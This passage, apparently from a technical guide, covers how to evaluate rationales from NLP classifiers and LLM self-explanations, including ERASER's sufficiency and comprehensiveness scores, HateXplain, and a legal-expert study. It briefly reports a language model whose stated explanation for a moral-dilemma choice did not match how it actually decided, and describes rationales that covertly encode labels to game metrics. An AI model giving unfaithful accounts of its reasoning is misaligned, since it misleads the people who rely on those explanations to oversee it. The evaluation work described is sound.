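For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

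The percentages don't carry over directly to quotations because these were free explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) tested something closer to quoting by having ten open models edit a text just enough to reverse their own prediction. Larger models succeeded more often. When the models first had to identify the key evidence, their edits overlapped more with human marks but reversed the prediction less often. Asking for evidence can therefore make an explanation look more sensible without making it a better account of the model's decision.

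To make the quotation the actual basis for a prediction, a developer can use two separate calls:

1. Give the model the full text and ask only for quotations, with a limit on their length.
2. Check automatically that every quotation appears word for word in the text, and remove any commentary.
3. Start a new conversation that contains only the task and the quotations, and ask for the label.

The system outputs the label from step 3. This restores certification of exclusion for the second call, as long as nothing else carries over from the first. The first call can still act as a dominant selector. If the text is a well-known review, the model may also recognize it from a short quotation and recall the rest. Testing on private or newly written texts avoids this problem.

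The developer should also ask for a label from the full text in a third conversation and count how often it differs from the label based on the quotations. If they often differ, the quotations are leaving out something that affects the model's label, and a person should review the texts with differing labels before anyone relies on either one.

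## Judging whether the rationales are any good

However the system was built, the developer should first compare its accuracy with that of a full-text classifier of the same architecture, then compare the words it selects with the words that people marked, with every system keeping the same share of words. The developer should then repeat the training from several random starts to see how much both results vary. Tests with readers should come last, because they are expensive and could be wasted on a model from a single unlucky training run.

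### Why high accuracy alone shows little

Ruggeri and Signorelli tested several systems on a toy dataset with a known right answer. Each text is a random string of 20 characters containing one of three patterns ("aba", "baa" or "abc"), which determines the label. They added fragments of the other patterns so that a selector would have to keep all three characters to identify the label. The table shows averages over several random starts, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

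| Method | Label F1 | Rationale F1 | Characters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 99.8 | 54.1 ± 4.0 | 2.96 |
| MGR | 99.9 | 50.3 ± 11.2 | 3.01 |
| MCD | 99.9 | 65.7 ± 3.8 | 3.04 |
| G-RAT | 99.4 | 50.2 ± 7.8 | 2.96 |
| GenSPP | 99.0 | 76.0 ± 0.6 | 2.29 |

All five systems labelled almost every string correctly. But in the first four, between a third and a half of the selected characters were wrong, and GenSPP kept fewer characters than the task is supposed to require. If the dataset works as designed, the choice of which characters to keep must have conveyed information about the label in every system.

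The same thing happens with real texts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) present *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven tasks with human marks. On one task, the reading-comprehension set MultiRC, they trained the system of Lei and colleagues with and without the marks. With the marks, it had a label F1 of 0.655 and a rationale F1 of 0.456. Without them, the selector's training collapsed and its rationale F1 was zero, but the label F1 was still 0.648.

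### Matching the selection rate and repeating the runs

A selector can raise its F1 against human marks just by keeping more words. Suppose people marked 15% of the tokens and a selector chooses at random. Its precision is 0.15 at any length, and its recall equals its selection rate. Keeping 15% of the tokens gives an F1 of 0.15, keeping half gives 0.23, and keeping the whole text gives 0.26. A fair comparison therefore requires training every system to select at the same rate, preferably repeating this at two or three rates, and listing the score of random selection beside each result. Cutting the rationales to a common length after training is a poor substitute, because the predictor has not trained on rationales of that length.

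One run is also not enough to judge the rationales, because they can vary widely between runs even when accuracy is stable. In the toy results, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.04 points for MGR's label F1 but 11.2 points for its rationale F1.

FR's average rationale F1 is 3.9 points higher than G-RAT's. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is √[(4.0² + 7.8²)/5], which is also about 3.9, so the runs cannot show which method is better. Developers should report every run, including the failures, because the system they deploy comes from a single run.

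### How ERASER measures faithfulness

Agreement with people measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues use two scores that need no human marks. Let ŷ be the label that a classifier predicts from the full text x, and let z be the rationale:

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | z),
comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | complement).

Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 on the full beer review, 0.88 on "gorgeous amber" alone and 0.40 on the other eight words. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, so the two words alone support nearly the same prediction. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52, so removing them lowers the probability substantially. A good rationale should have a sufficiency near zero and a high comprehensiveness. For methods that score each word rather than selecting or rejecting it, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over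 the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

Papers define sufficiency in different ways. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the subtraction, which gives −0.04 for the beer review. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) subtracts the drop in probability from 1, which gives 0.96. Higher is better in both versions, but lower is better in the original.

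Carton and colleagues also adjust the scores for what the classifier predicts from an empty text. If it gives an empty text a probability of 0.50, removing every word lowers the probability by 0.42. Keeping only the rationale avoids 0.38 of that drop, so its normalized sufficiency is 0.38/0.42, or about 0.90. Keeping only the complement lowers the probability by 0.52, more than an empty text does, because "smells stale" counts against the beer. Dividing 0.52 by 0.42 gives about 1.24, which they cap at 1.

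This adjustment matters most when one label is the default. In a set of Wikipedia comments, people marked personal attacks and usually left harmless comments unmarked. The classifier predicted "no attack" from an empty text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment looked almost perfectly sufficient. Normalization showed that such rationales were barely more informative than no text. Without it, GenSPP's empty rationales for non-hateful posts would also look more sufficient than they are.

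### Why these scores mislead for a selective system

In selective rationalization, the predictor trains only on rationales. Of the three probabilities in the example, only 0.88 is the system's real output. The other two come from giving the predictor a full text and a complement, neither of which it receives in use. Its outputs for such inputs can be arbitrary, like those of the hotel predictor that labelled every full review negative.

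Suppose a second training run selects the same two words and again gives 0.88, but its predictor gives 0.60 on the full text and 0.70 on the complement. Sufficiency is now −0.28 and comprehensiveness is −0.10, although neither the rationale nor the prediction has changed. Running the whole system on the full text doesn't help either, because the selector picks the same two words and the output is again 0.88, so sufficiency is zero whatever the words are.

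DeYoung and colleagues don't compute these scores for systems that pass only the selected words to the predictor. They regard such systems as faithful by construction and measure only how well their rationales match those people chose. Like certification of exclusion, faithfulness in this sense applies to the predictor but not to how the selector chooses words.

The scores are also unreliable for ordinary classifiers, because they were trained on full texts rather than fragments. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A developer trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then replaces a word with a placeholder to see how much it mattered. The placeholder never appeared in the training data for this task, so the output depends largely on the network's random starting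 values and other training settings. The score then reflects those settings rather than what the classifier learned about the word.

Hsia and colleagues exploited this weakness. They trained a detector to recognize whether an input was a full text, an explanation or a text with its explanation removed. Their program sent full texts to the original classifier, but gave the label a probability of 1 for an explanation and 0 for a text with its explanation removed. On film reviews explained by attention weights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 without any change to the classifier's predictions or explanations on full texts. Even for randomly chosen words, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the original 0.38 for LIME, the best of the ordinary methods.

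Hase and colleagues make fragments familiar to a classifier by adding a second copy of each text during training, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. A developer of a selective system can train a separate classifier this way and use it to score the rationales. The scores measure how much evidence the words give that classifier, but not what the system's own predictor relied on. Hase and colleagues raise the same objection to EVAL-X. Hsia and colleagues also found two simple ways of encoding the label that get the best possible EVAL-X scores, so rationales that score highly with a separate classifier may still be encoding the label.

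### What a sufficiency score measures

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested whether good sufficiency scores identify human rationales that a model can learn from. They fine-tuned four small language models on six datasets, with three random starts each, and checked whether a model could learn to find the words people had marked and whether training its attention to follow those marks improved its classifications.

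Sufficiency was unrelated to how well the models found the marked words. Its correlation with the benefit of attention training was −0.49 for BERT, which is in the expected direction, but six datasets are too few to support a conclusion (p = 0.33). The other three models showed little or no correlation.

For individual texts, the models tended to be right more often when the score was high. Kamp and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a high score is supposed to mean that the rationale is missing something. On the task where attention training had helped BERT most, the trained model was right 62 percentage points more often on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score measures how the words outside the rationale affect the prediction,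 and they propose calling it "contextual impact".

The way the score is calculated may explain part of this pattern. Their example uses the probability of the correct label. A score of 0.6 is possible only if the classifier gives that label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, which makes the prediction correct. A score of −0.6 is possible only if that probability is at most 0.4. High scores would therefore tend to go with correct predictions even if the words were marked at random.

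Still, the new name describes the formula better than the old one. If a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.52 on the full text and 0.50 on the single word "the", sufficiency is 0.02, which is a very good score even though the word contains no evidence for the label. The score is good because the rest of the text barely changes the classifier's output.

### Faults in the beer and hotel test sets

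Human marks avoid these difficulties, but the test sets with such marks have other faults, which is why Ruggeri and Signorelli rejected the beer and hotel reviews.

The overlap between training and test texts rewards memorization, because a review that appears in both can raise the predictor's score even if the selected words are arbitrary. Developers who still use these collections should remove duplicates and near-duplicates before training.

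The test sets here contain 200 to 800 texts, too few to measure small differences in accuracy reliably. If a system is right on 85% of 200 reviews, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points in each direction, and with 800 reviews it still extends about 2.5 points. Many of the accuracy gains that papers report on these datasets are smaller than that.

Each text has only one set of marks, so we can't tell how well a second person would have agreed. The two people who labelled the beer sentences for McAuley and colleagues agreed closely about which aspect each sentence concerned, but choosing the words that justify a rating is more subjective.

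### When human marks are a poor standard

Even careful annotators may mark too much or too little. Carton and colleagues looked for unnecessary marks by randomly removing a growing share of the marked words and tracking sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If several marked phrases make the same point, sufficiency falls slowly because the remaining phrases still support the prediction. Comprehensiveness falls quickly because the removed phrases join the complement and support the prediction there. They saw this pattern in film reviews, short film-review snippets and the Wikipedia comments. On such texts, a selector that finds one of three equivalent phrases has adequate evidence but a recall of about a third.

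They also found marks that left out something essential. One task asks whether a text supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the title, so nobody can tell from the marked words which album the date belongs to. In one Wikipedia comment that contained two insults, the annotator marked only one. Removing that insult barely changed the prediction, because the other was still there.

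How much text a person marks at once affects which kind of selector scores best. If a person marks the whole ten-word beer review as one sentence about appearance, a selector that keeps "gorgeous amber" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. A selector that keeps the entire sentence, including "smells stale", scores 1 on all three.

The ERASER results follow this pattern. On FEVER, where people marked whole sentences, a pipeline that selects sentences had a rationale F1 of 0.812, compared with 0.234 for the word selector of Lei and colleagues. On film reviews, where people marked phrases, the word selector scored higher, at 0.285 against 0.145. Both systems had trained on human marks. They also differ in other ways, so the unit of selection may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a ranking from data with marked sentences need not hold for data with marked phrases.

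ERASER also includes a more forgiving measure than exact matching. It divides the number of tokens that two passages share by the number that appear in either of them, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. If a person marked "a gorgeous amber" and the selector kept "gorgeous amber", the ratio is 2/3, which counts as a match. Keeping only "amber" would lower the ratio to 1/3, which doesn't.

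### What the ERASER tasks add

The seven ERASER tasks cover a much wider range of texts than beer and hotel reviews. In Evidence Inference, the task is to decide from a medical trial report whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, and CoS-E has multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The last column of the table shows how well people agreed with each other's marks, or with the majority.

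| Task | Average tokens | Test items | Human agreement (token F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 4,761 | 959 | not measured |
| BoolQ | 3,583 | 2,817 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 200 | 0.80 |
| FEVER | 327 | 6,111 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 303 | 4,848 | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | 28 | 1,092 | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI | 16 | 16,429 | 0.80 |

The agreement figures give a rough idea of how high a selector's F1 can usefully go. On film reviews, a selector with an F1 of 0.80 agrees with the marks about as well as a person does. The true limit may be a little lower, because on some tasks DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority that included the annotator's own vote. The FEVER figure also comes from only 24 documents.

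The benchmark's training and test sets share no source documents, except in BoolQ. For some tasks, DeYoung and colleagues also collected marks meant to cover all the evidence, which makes recall easier to interpret. But the film-review test set is as small as the smallest one Ruggeri and Signorelli rejected.

### What HateXplain adds

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three people also marked the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 words per post on average, and the average post has 23.4 tokens.

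Because three people labelled each post, their disagreement can be measured. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.46. Mathew and colleagues say this is much higher than for other hate-speech datasets, but it is still modest. They excluded from their analysis 919 posts for which all three annotators chose different labels.

Anyone who uses the marks also has to decide how to merge them. Suppose one person marks words A, B and C, another marks B and C, and a third marks C and D. The union has four words, the majority vote has two, and the intersection has one. Ruggeri and Signorelli used the majority vote and found that it made the marked passages less connected, which puts selectors with a penalty for gaps at a disadvantage. Kamp and colleagues compared the union with the intersection and found that the union had better sufficiency scores with all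 four of their models and was mostly more useful for training. Words that only one annotator marked can therefore be informative.

Some of the labels are doubtful. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) identified 335 test posts with apparently inconsistent labels, about a sixth of their test set. Removing these posts raised their system's label F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. But they found the posts by analysing model predictions, and removing texts on which models disagree with the labels will raise a model's score even if some of those labels are right. The gain therefore doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

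A simple word list can also easily match many of the marks in this dataset. The three most common content words in the marks appear in 30% of the hateful posts and 47% of the offensive ones. A developer should therefore compare a selector with a program that highlights known slurs, and check its results separately on posts that contain none.

The better classifier did not produce better highlights on HateXplain either. Eilertsen and colleagues report results for models trained on the human marks. BERT, with its attention weights used as the explanation, had a label F1 of 0.687 and a rationale F1 of 0.411. A recurrent network had a lower label F1, 0.629, but a higher rationale F1, 0.506.

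### Do the shortest rationales help readers most?

Selective systems usually favour short rationales, on the assumption that people find them easier to use. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with film reviews. They built a selector called LimitedInk that can keep any chosen share of the text, and used it to extract 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each of 100 reviews. For comparison, they selected random passages of the same lengths.

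In the main study, 110 online workers saw only the selected words and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. Ellipses of random length replaced the hidden text, so workers couldn't tell how long the review was. No worker saw the same review twice, which prevented them from piecing it together from several rationales.

When readers saw 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with LimitedInk's selections and 63% of the time with random words. Longer selections did help. With 40% of the text, readers' F1 on negative reviews was 0.80 with LimitedInk's selections and 0.70 with random words. Beyond about 40%, adding more text helped little, but most earlier work on the same reviews had kept only 10% to 30%.

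Length is probably not the whole explanation. Readers in the earlier L2X experiment agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time after seeing ten words per review. The reviews in Shen and colleagues' study are much longer, so even a tenth of one usually contains several times as many words. L2X picks individual words, while LimitedInk favours unbroken passages, which may contain fewer words that express an opinion. The two studies used different reviews and readers, so comparing them doesn't show which way of selecting words is better.

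Shen and colleagues also used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so their results don't show whether rationales help a reader notice a wrong prediction, which is the main reason for showing rationales to a moderator or a doctor. To test that, a study has to include the system's mistakes and measure how often readers catch them.

### Legal experts and the European Court of Human Rights

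*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, January 2026) shows how far automatic scores can be from expert judgement. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They first had to build a new dataset because many labels in older ones were wrong. In one earlier test set, only 382 of the 1,024 cases labelled as having no violation belonged in that category. Most of the others were cases that the court had refused to consider.

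The rationales came from two post hoc methods. MaRC searches for a mask that keeps the prediction intact, while ISR scores words in several ways and picks the result that works best for each text. The evaluation covered ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One legal expert marked the relevant facts in each case. A second expert then saw only the passages selected by MaRC, ISR or the first expert, and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to reach it.

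| Method | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | not tested |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had by far the best automatic scores, yet most of its rationales were useless to the expert. Many of the extracts were fragments, such as "stated that, based", or dates without an event. The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages, but fewer tokens in total than MaRC (3,959 compared with 5,183).

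The study does not show that MaRC misrepresented the classifier. If the classifier relied on dates and broken phrases, a faithful explanation should include them, and the expert's verdict is as much a criticism of the classifier as of the method. The results also don't apply directly to selective rationalization, where training and penalties for gaps can produce more readable passages. Ten cases with a single final judge are a small sample, though Namazov and colleagues note that even these cost thousands of euros.

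They also tried replacing the second expert with language models. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did best at judging whether the passages were enough, with a kappa of 0.40 against the expert. The confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the real agreement could range from almost none to substantial. Newer models may do better, but a developer would still have to compare their judgments with an expert's before relying on them.

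### A reporting checklist

A report on a selective system should include:

- the accuracy of the system and of a full-text classifier with the same architecture, along with the number of test texts;
- the selection rate that the system actually reached and the share of empty rationales, separately for each label;
- precision, recall and F1 against human marks, with the score of random selection at the same rate;
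- the results of every random start, and the rule for choosing the run that goes into use;
- the origin of the marks, including whether people marked words or sentences, how many people marked each text, how well they agreed, and how the developer merged their marks;
- the result of a search for texts that appear in both the training and test sets;
- for any sufficiency or comprehensiveness score, the formula, the model that produced the probabilities, the kind of text it trained on, and its output for an empty text;
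- the results of the complement and attack checks for hidden codes;
- for any study with readers, exactly what they saw, how they did with random passages and with full texts, and how often they noticed the system's mistakes.
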